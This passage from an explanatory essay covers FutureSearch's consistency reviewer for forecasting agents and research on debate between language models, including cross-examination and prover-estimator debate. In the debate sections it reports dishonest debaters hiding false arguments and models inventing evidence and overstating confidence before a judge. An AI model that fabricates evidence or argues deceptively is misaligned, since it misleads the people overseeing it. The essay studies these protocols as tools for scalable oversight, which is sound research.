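| Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's agent software | 0.0014 | not significant |
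| Three others | 0.0003 to 0.0014 | not significant |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0003 | not significant |

The less consistent agents tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between points moved and improvement. FutureSearch concludes that an operator can immediately improve an agent that is accurate but inconsistent. ArbitrageForecaster, which applied fixed formulas to small groups of questions, did not reliably improve accuracy.

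These gains are small. Claude Sonnet 5 has a Brier score of 0.139 on FutureSearch's leaderboard, which uses a larger set of questions, so even the largest gain is only about 2% of that score. The average gain on the forecasts that the reviewer changed was 0.0048. Comparing this with the gains over all questions suggests that the reviewer changed roughly a third of the forecasts.

All nine agents improved, but this is weaker evidence than nine independent improvements would be, because the agents answered the same questions and a revision that helps one often helps the others. The sizes of the gains are also unstable. An earlier version of FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* reported gains of 0.0008 to 0.0021 for eight agents, including GPT-5.6, whose gain in the later results is 0.0026.

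### Consistency or a second opinion?

The reviewer is a language model with its own knowledge of politics, business and science, so it may improve a forecast by making it fit the others or by using that knowledge to estimate the answer more accurately.

All of FutureSearch's main findings could arise without any contradictions between questions. Suppose an event has a true probability of 20%, and one agent forecasts 25% while another forecasts 35%. A reviewer who thinks the answer is 22% replaces both forecasts with that number. The better forecast moves by 3 points and its expected Brier score improves by 0.002, while the worse one moves by 13 points and improves by 0.022. The less accurate forecast is moved further, and the repair helps both agents but helps the worse one more, even though there is only one question and therefore no inconsistency between questions to fix.

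Two facts about the method limit this explanation without ruling it out. The reviewer leaves isolated questions alone, so it doesn't forecast everything again. It also costs only a few dollars for the whole benchmark, compared with a few thousand for the agents' research, so it can't be doing much new research. But a model can apply what it learned in training at almost no cost, and the related questions may only determine which forecasts it applies that knowledge to.

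The reviewer's knowledge could also be more recent than the agents'. FutureSearch checked Claude Opus 5 for this problem because its training data runs to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. The model failed to name the winners of several events from that spring, and its advantage was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its training ended. FutureSearch found no leaked outcomes but could not rule out that more recent background knowledge helped. The reviewing model needs the same checks, since its recent knowledge could improve every agent's forecasts.

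FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result, since the review is on by default in the forecaster it sells, according to its *World Modeling*. The company acknowledges in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* that a team can overfit a benchmark it keeps testing against, and says it therefore relies on outside tournaments. Its system placed second of 284 in a summer 2026 tournament for forecasting bots on Metaculus. That is independent evidence for the whole system, which combines several agents' forecasts, but it doesn't show how much the review contributes. The research group Epoch AI also publishes BTF-3 scores, but it takes them from FutureSearch's page.

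### A comparison that would separate the two effects

FutureSearch could give the same reviewing model one question at a time, with the agent's forecast and reasoning but no related questions. If accuracy improved just as much, the gains would come from a second opinion. If it improved less, the related questions would account for the difference.

Even that difference could reflect more than consistency, because research on one question may turn up facts that matter for another. A further test could show the reviewer the research on related questions but hide the probabilities, so that the reviewer could use the facts but not check whether the agent's numbers fit together.

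FutureSearch's descriptions of the method report neither comparison, only scores before and after the review. Customers can switch the review off, but that reveals only its total effect. Both comparisons would be cheap to run, at a few dollars per review, but measuring the result would be harder. The review's total effect is at most about 0.003, and the difference between two kinds of review would probably be smaller.

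The company has separated two other causes of accuracy in this way. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 led an earlier version of the benchmark because of better research or better judgment. The researchers gave four models the same research summaries and no access to search. Opus's Brier score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed, from 0.143 to 0.141, which put Gemini ahead. Opus's lead therefore came largely from its research. The paper also lists forecasts on related questions among five ways to improve accuracy, but it doesn't measure their effect separately.

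*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* contains the closest published test of the review's two effects. The study trained one reconciler to read groups of related questions and another to read ten runs of the same question. It also gave the related questions and reasoning to GPT-5.1 without extra training. In the table, "contradictions" means the squared error on probabilities that should add up to 1.

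| | Brier score | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, related questions | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained, ten runs of one question | −8.9% | −58% |
| GPT-5.1, related questions | −5.8% | −18% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts, no reviewer | −2.8% | −100% |

The two trained versions did not differ significantly in accuracy, although one left many more contradictions. GPT-5.1 removed few contradictions but improved accuracy about twice as much as the repair that removed all of them. A reviewer can therefore make forecasts more accurate without making them much more consistent.

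FutureSearch's gains may not have the same source. Ten runs of one question also add information, and averaging them without a reviewer improved the Brier score by 6.6%. Related questions may help similarly, by supplying more reasoning about the same situation. FutureSearch's reviewer also works across much larger sets of questions than these groups of about seven, so it may find connections that a small group lacks.

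### Mistakes that fit together

One mistaken belief can produce a set of forecasts that are consistent but wrong, although FutureSearch argues that such a set must describe a different world coherently and that this takes effort. Liptay and colleagues describe a forecast about a Nigerian university lecturers' union that had begun a two-week warning strike. Claude Opus 4.6 took the union president's threats at face value and gave a 72% chance of a further strike lasting at least a week. A second run gave 75%. The union suspended its action and later signed an agreement with the government. If asked whether universities would close or whether talks would fail, a model with the same belief would probably have given answers that were equally mistaken but consistent with each other.

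The 72% forecast did conflict with some of the evidence, including progress on five of the union's seven demands. A reviewer who noticed this could have corrected the forecast, but they would have been correcting the model's judgment rather than a conflict between its forecasts.

FutureSearch calls an agent that answers 50% to everything perfectly consistent, but it isn't consistent by the standard of the Austria example. If any invasion and an invasion of Austria both have a 50% chance, an invasion would be certain to include Austria. A reviewer with common sense would lower both numbers a lot, mostly because each is far too high on its own.

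The distinction between consistency and knowledge matters most when an agent knows more than the reviewer. If the agent finds good evidence for an unusual forecast, the reviewer may consider the forecast implausible and move it toward the conventional view. This makes the forecast less accurate and counts against the agent's consistency. The problem did not distort the ranking in FutureSearch's study, because Claude Opus 5 came first on both measures, but the risk grows as agents improve unless the reviewer improves too.

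It also affects FutureSearch's intended use of the measure, which is to choose agents for questions whose answers are decades away. The questions in the study resolved within weeks or months. On a 30-year question, nobody can yet check whether the reviewer's view is better than the agent's.

FutureSearch advises customers who ask the same question several times to switch the review off, because it pulls later answers toward earlier ones. With the review on, five similar answers may reflect one early mistake, and averaging them won't correct it.

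## Debates between models: verdicts that need not fit together

In a debate, models respond to each other's arguments before the final answer is chosen. The term covers two procedures. In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote usually picks the result. In *judged debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits.

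The models may discuss related questions, but in both procedures the vote or verdict normally covers only the question at hand, and nothing ensures that it is consistent with the verdicts of other debates.

### Ten likely steps and an unlikely conclusion

Suppose a judge hears ten debates, one on each step of an argument, and gives each step a 95% chance of being true. An eleventh debate is about whether all ten steps are true. The judge hears different speeches and gives that a 30% chance.

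Each step has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 10 × 5% = 50%. The probability that all ten are true must be at least 50%, however the steps are related, so the answer of 30% is incoherent. If the steps were independent, the probability would be about 60%. The 50% minimum is the lower limit from the "and" check for forecasters, extended from two events to ten.

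A bettor could sell a ticket on each step for $0.95 and buy one on the conclusion for $0.30, which brings in $9.20 overall. If all ten steps are true, the bettor owes $10 and collects $1. Otherwise the bettor owes at most $9. Either way, the bettor keeps at least $0.20.

The nearest coherent forecast by squared distance only lowers the probability of each step from 0.95 to 0.932 and raises that of the conclusion from 0.30 to 0.318. Small errors in many debates can add up to a large contradiction, so the judge need not have made a large error in any of them.

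Yes/no verdicts can conflict even if the judge's probabilities are coherent. Suppose an argument has ten independent steps, each with a 93% chance of being true. The probability that all ten are true is 48%, so a judge who says yes to anything above 50% accepts every step but rejects the conclusion that all ten are true. Unlike in the three-judge court, this contradiction doesn't require any disagreement between judges.

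### Why discussion may not improve on a vote

Debates would produce fewer contradictions if they made verdicts more accurate, because true answers never conflict. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether debate improves accuracy on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and other subjects. Five copies of a small model answered each question, then read all the answers and revised their own. The table gives average accuracy.

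| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting immediately, without debate, was most accurate for both models. Qwen's whole gap comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right on 99% of questions without debate and 76% after two rounds. On the other six benchmarks, its vote averaged 73.2% without debate and 73.4% after two rounds. Llama's vote was still about 2.5 points more accurate without debate when arithmetic is excluded.

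Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model. Each debater has a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, each debater adds 1 to an answer's weight for every debater that gave that answer.

Suppose five debaters each start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers are correct, which raises the weights to 6 and 4, or 60% again. A round with five correct answers gives 8 and 2, and a round with only one gives 4 and 6, but these changes cancel out on average. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a *martingale*.

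The majority vote can become less accurate even when each debater's expected accuracy stays the same. In this example, the majority of the five debaters is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% after one round. By then all five have read the same answers, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.

The result requires each debater to be as likely to be right, on average, as the debaters it reads. The model also treats an answer as a vote and leaves out the reasons behind it, so it can't represent a debater that changes its answer because it found an error in its own proof.

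Choi and colleagues tried to make debate favor correct answers by having Qwen keep any answer that matched the previous majority, or copy the majority 30% of the time. After five rounds, these changes raised average accuracy from about 71% to 75.2% and 75.8%, still below the 76.9% for a vote without debate.

### Puzzles settled one role at a time

Debate helped much more in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which tested models on logic puzzles. Each player in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who can do either. The models proposed roles for all the players, debated one player at a time and revised their answers. A separate majority vote then decided each player's role, and a supervising model broke ties.

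The roles are linked, so these votes can produce an impossible combination. In one of the puzzles, Rachel, Violet, Olivia and Peter make statements about each other, and a hint says that exactly one of them is a spy. Here is an invented set of answers from three models:

| | Rachel | Violet | Olivia | Peter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | knight | knight | knave | spy |
| Model 2 | knight | knight | spy | knave |
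| Model 3 | spy | knight | knave | knave |
| Majority | knight | knight | knave | knave |

Each model's answer has one spy, but the majority vote has none. Based on the hint alone, three repairs are equally good, because Rachel, Olivia and Peter each have one vote for spy. The players' statements break the tie, because only model 1's answer is consistent with all of them.

The table shows the share of puzzles that the votes solved completely.

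| | 4 players | 6 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 17.3% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| After debate | 69.3% | 46.7% | 36.0% |

If every puzzle has exactly one solution, as this one does, any wrong set of roles breaks at least one rule, so these figures also indicate how often the voted answers were contradictory. After the debate, that would be about 31% of the cases with four players and 64% of those with eight. The voting didn't necessarily cause all of these contradictions, since some models' own answers must have been inconsistent too. A constraint solver would remove them all, but only by solving the puzzle itself, which has just 1,024 possible combinations with eight players and one spy.

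Several differences could explain why debate helped here but not in Choi and colleagues' experiment. Many teams here mixed strong and weak models, and a logical argument is easier to check than a claim about medicine. The models also reconsidered every player during the debate, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than from the other models' arguments. Wu and colleagues conclude that a team's strongest model limits the team's performance. A second pass through all the players had no significant effect.

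The models rarely resisted a wrong majority. Those that began a round in a correct majority were still right at the end more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, in only 3.6%. Though uncommon, these corrections contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change.

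### Consensus and competition

Debaters can also agree too early. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models looked for mistakes in other models' answers. The two models often made mistakes on different items, so someone who always sided with the right one would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone.

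The usual kinds of debate achieved little of this potential. When the debaters sought consensus, they scored close to the average of the two models, because the stronger one often gave up a correct answer. When they defended opposite answers before a judge, they invented evidence and exaggerated their confidence. For four of the six pairs, this competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model alone, on a 100-point scale that penalizes missed mistakes more than false alarms.

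Chen, Niu and colleagues then told the debaters to supply missing evidence and concede correct points, and had a program check their quotations against the source. Only this version beat the better model on average.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason for preferring collaboration. If a judge ignores the debaters, they gain nothing by being informative, and if their speeches are uninformative, the judge is right to ignore them. Competitive debate can get stuck in this state. But the proof compares the worst stable outcome of competitive debate with the best stable outcome of collaborative debate, so the ranking partly follows from the definitions. The paper cites other experiments that found competitive debates informative.

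### Averaging whole theories

Agreement doesn't prevent contradictions if the debaters average more than one belief at a time. In *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2012) simulated agents who each hold a theory, which is the set of worlds they consider possible. Each agent polls itself and the agents whose theories are similar enough to its own. It then counts a world as possible if more than half of them do, and as impossible if fewer than half do. In a tie, it keeps its current view of that world.

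Suppose the questions are whether magnetic monopoles exist and whether it will rain tomorrow. Three agents are each certain of a different world:

| | Monopoles and rain | Monopoles only | Rain only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | possible | no | no | no |
| Agent 2 | no | possible | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | no | possible | no |
| Share who say possible | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If all three take each other into account, each rules out all four worlds, so they agree completely on a theory that can't be true.

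Agents rarely adopted contradictions in the simulations. With three agents, two questions and the narrowest definition of "similar enough" that allows a contradiction, 24 of the 3,375 possible starting points (0.7%) led to one. The probability that an agent would adopt a contradiction in the first round of averaging was below 2% in every setting, and it falls toward zero as the number of agents or questions grows.

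The low rates depend on the starting theories, which Wenmackers and colleagues drew at random. A random theory leaves about half of the worlds possible. If three agents are each certain of one of the four worlds, chosen at random, they all pick different worlds in 24 of 64 cases, or 37.5%, and all of those cases end in a contradiction. Language models usually give a definite answer, which makes them more like these agents.

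Opinionated agents can avoid the problem by voting on the two questions instead of the four worlds. In the table, two of the three expect monopoles and two expect rain, so the vote selects the first world. But an agent who believes only that at least one of the two statements is true cannot vote on either.

### Questioning a copy of the debater

In judged debate, contradictions can help expose a false argument. In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people debate tricky physics questions before judges who didn't know the subject. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The dishonest debater often escaped exposure by using a word in two senses.

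For example, a debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the count for the first range, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent challenges the second, 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible, but together they count 5 twice.

The team's remedy was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question copies of the opponent that can't communicate with each other. Here the honest debater asks a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second part of the claim is false, because only 7 is left. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and their counts can't simply be added. If the opponent later gives a different definition, the honest debater can show both answers to the judge.

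In theory, cross-examination lets an honest debater convince a judge with limited time of the answers to a much larger class of problems. It raises the limit from PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are far too long for the judge to read. The copies have to commit to one version of such a proof, and the opponent can test it at any point.

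Cross-examination detects answers that differ between copies, but not a false belief that all the copies share, just as averaging repeated runs of GPT-OSS-120B left most of its incoherence in place. An honest debater's copies might also disagree by chance about an obscure question. Because cross-examination compares answers only within one debate, a debater could define "between" differently in the next one.

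### Prover-estimator debate

Some false arguments contain no contradiction that an opponent can find. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. A fast test can show the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the ten sub-claims is false. But finding out which would require factoring the number, which may be too hard for both of them. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has also occurred in experiments.

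*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by giving the debaters different tasks. The *prover* makes an argument, and the *estimator* only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover's first reward is larger on average if the estimator agrees with its answer.
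2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw selects one combination according to these probabilities, and a fixed rule determines whether the original claim would then be true (1) or false (0).
5. If the prover said "too low", it gains this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it gains the reverse. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
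6. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the debate continues with the estimator's probability for it. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Steps 2 to 5 are a consistency check with the prover as the bettor. On average, the prover gains the difference between the estimator's probability for a claim and the probability that its sub-claims imply. If the estimator gives the claim 30% and then gives each of ten necessary sub-claims 95%, a prover who said "too low" gains at least 0.2 on average. The protocol multiplies rewards by a factor that grows each round, so later rounds count most.

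The estimator can reject the argument about the large number without finding the factor. Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor below the number's square root. The estimator assigns a 10% probability to each of the ten cases where exactly one sub-claim is false. Each sub-claim then has a 90% probability of being true, while the original claim has a probability of 0. These probabilities are coherent because it is certain that one of the ten sub-claims is false.

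The prover can't exploit them either. If it picks a sub-claim at random and challenges 90% as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, which averages to zero. To gain on average, the prover needs information about the sub-claims that the estimator lacks.

### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. One covers an honest prover who knows the answers to all the sub-claims and whose argument is *stable*. Such a prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, where d is the number of times the argument is broken down and ρ measures its stability. The other result covers every prover, honest or not. Some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to at most

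(share of questions the prover answers correctly) × 1/ρ^(d+1) + a small error.

A prover can therefore earn close to the honest reward only by answering nearly all the questions correctly. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but the proof limits how much more.

An argument has stability ρ if errors with probability ε in each sub-claim make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10, so if each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have a 50% chance of being wrong. This is the least stable an argument with ten sub-claims can be. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find it works has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. A July 2026 revision of the paper introduced this definition after three of its authors found an error in the main theorem.

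If a true argument isn't stable, the honest prover may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. The second result doesn't depend on stability, so a dishonest prover can't evade it by using an unstable argument.

The assumptions are demanding. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, guaranteeing that the prover answers at least 95% of questions correctly means that the prover's knowledge and the argument's stability can each fail on no more than about one question in 25,600. The proof's limit on the estimator's computation also grows eightfold with each additional sub-claim, for a total factor of 64 with two sub-claims and about a billion with ten, although a trained estimator might need much less computation.

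The estimator's probabilities can be wrong, as long as the prover can't exploit the errors on average. The rewards also compare probabilities only within a single debate, along the chain of sub-claims that the prover chooses. If the estimator gives a claim 30% in one debate and its negation 30% in another, neither prover is rewarded for pointing out the inconsistency.

### Verdicts calculated from argument graphs

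Other systems replace the judge's final verdict with a formula. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asks several small models for arguments for and against a claim, and sometimes for further arguments about those arguments. It merges all the arguments into one graph, and GPT-4o-mini gives each a score between 0 and 1. In one version GPT-4o-mini also scores the claim itself, while in the other the claim starts at 0.5.

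The formula first combines the supporting arguments' scores, s₁, s₂, …, into 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and does the same for the attacking arguments. If the combined support is stronger, the claim's score rises toward 1, covering a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the difference between the two results. If the combined attack is stronger, the score falls toward 0 in the same way. For example, supporting arguments with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.9. Against a single attack of 0.6, the difference is 0.3, and a claim that started at 0.5 rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. MArgE accepts any claim that scores at least 0.5.

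The table shows accuracy with three small models and one layer of arguments.

| | Common misconceptions | Multi-step questions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of the three models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| MArgE, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| Vote of three separate graphs, claim scored | 82.3% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| MArgE, claim scored | 83.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |

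Merging the graphs before calculating the verdict outperformed voting on separate verdicts by 1.4 to 3.3 points. But Ng and colleagues report the better of two merging methods for each result, which favors MArgE slightly. Most of the accuracy came from GPT-4o-mini's opinion of the claim, which added about 13 points on average across all versions of the system. On medical claims, GPT-4o-mini did better without the small models' arguments.

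Ng and colleagues also tested judged debate with the same models. When Llama and Phi debated common misconceptions, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were right between 59.4% and 84.2% of the time, depending on which model spoke first and which one defended the correct answer. Accuracy was much higher when Llama defended it. A judge this sensitive to the debaters could accept both a claim and its negation if the more persuasive model argued for each in turn.

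*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula but gets the arguments' scores partly from a tournament. One model writes arguments for both sides, and a judge compares each supporting argument with each attacking one. A Bradley-Terry model, the method that removed cycles from leaderboards, turns the results into a strength for each argument, which the system averages with the score the judge gave that argument directly.

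With Llama 3.1 8B writing the arguments and Llama 3.3 70B judging them, ART reached 75.6% accuracy on claims about common misconceptions. The 8B model alone got 63.0% when asked for a plain yes or no, and 70.4% when asked to reason first. But the 70B judge got 81.6% when Wadhwa and colleagues asked it directly whether each claim was true. Asked directly, it also beat every version of ART they report on the other two sets of claims. ART's argument graph lets people trace and challenge a verdict, but an operator who already has the stronger model gets lower accuracy from ART than from asking that model directly.

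Both systems build a separate graph for each claim, and their formulas don't ensure that the scores of logically linked claims are coherent. The final scores for A and "not A" do add up to 1 if the graph for "not A" contains the same arguments with the two sides swapped and its starting score is 1 minus that of A. In practice, the models write new arguments for each claim, so the two graphs may not mirror each other.

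The verdicts on a conjunction and its parts can be inconsistent even if the arguments and their scores stay the same. Suppose A and B each start at 0.5 and each have one supporting argument with a score of 0.6.

| | Combined support | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The graph for "A and B" contains both arguments, and the formula treats each as additional support, although each supports only half of the claim. The conjunction therefore scores higher than either A or B alone. One remedy would be to calculate the conjunction's score from the scores of A and B, as premise-based voting does for the court's verdict on liability.
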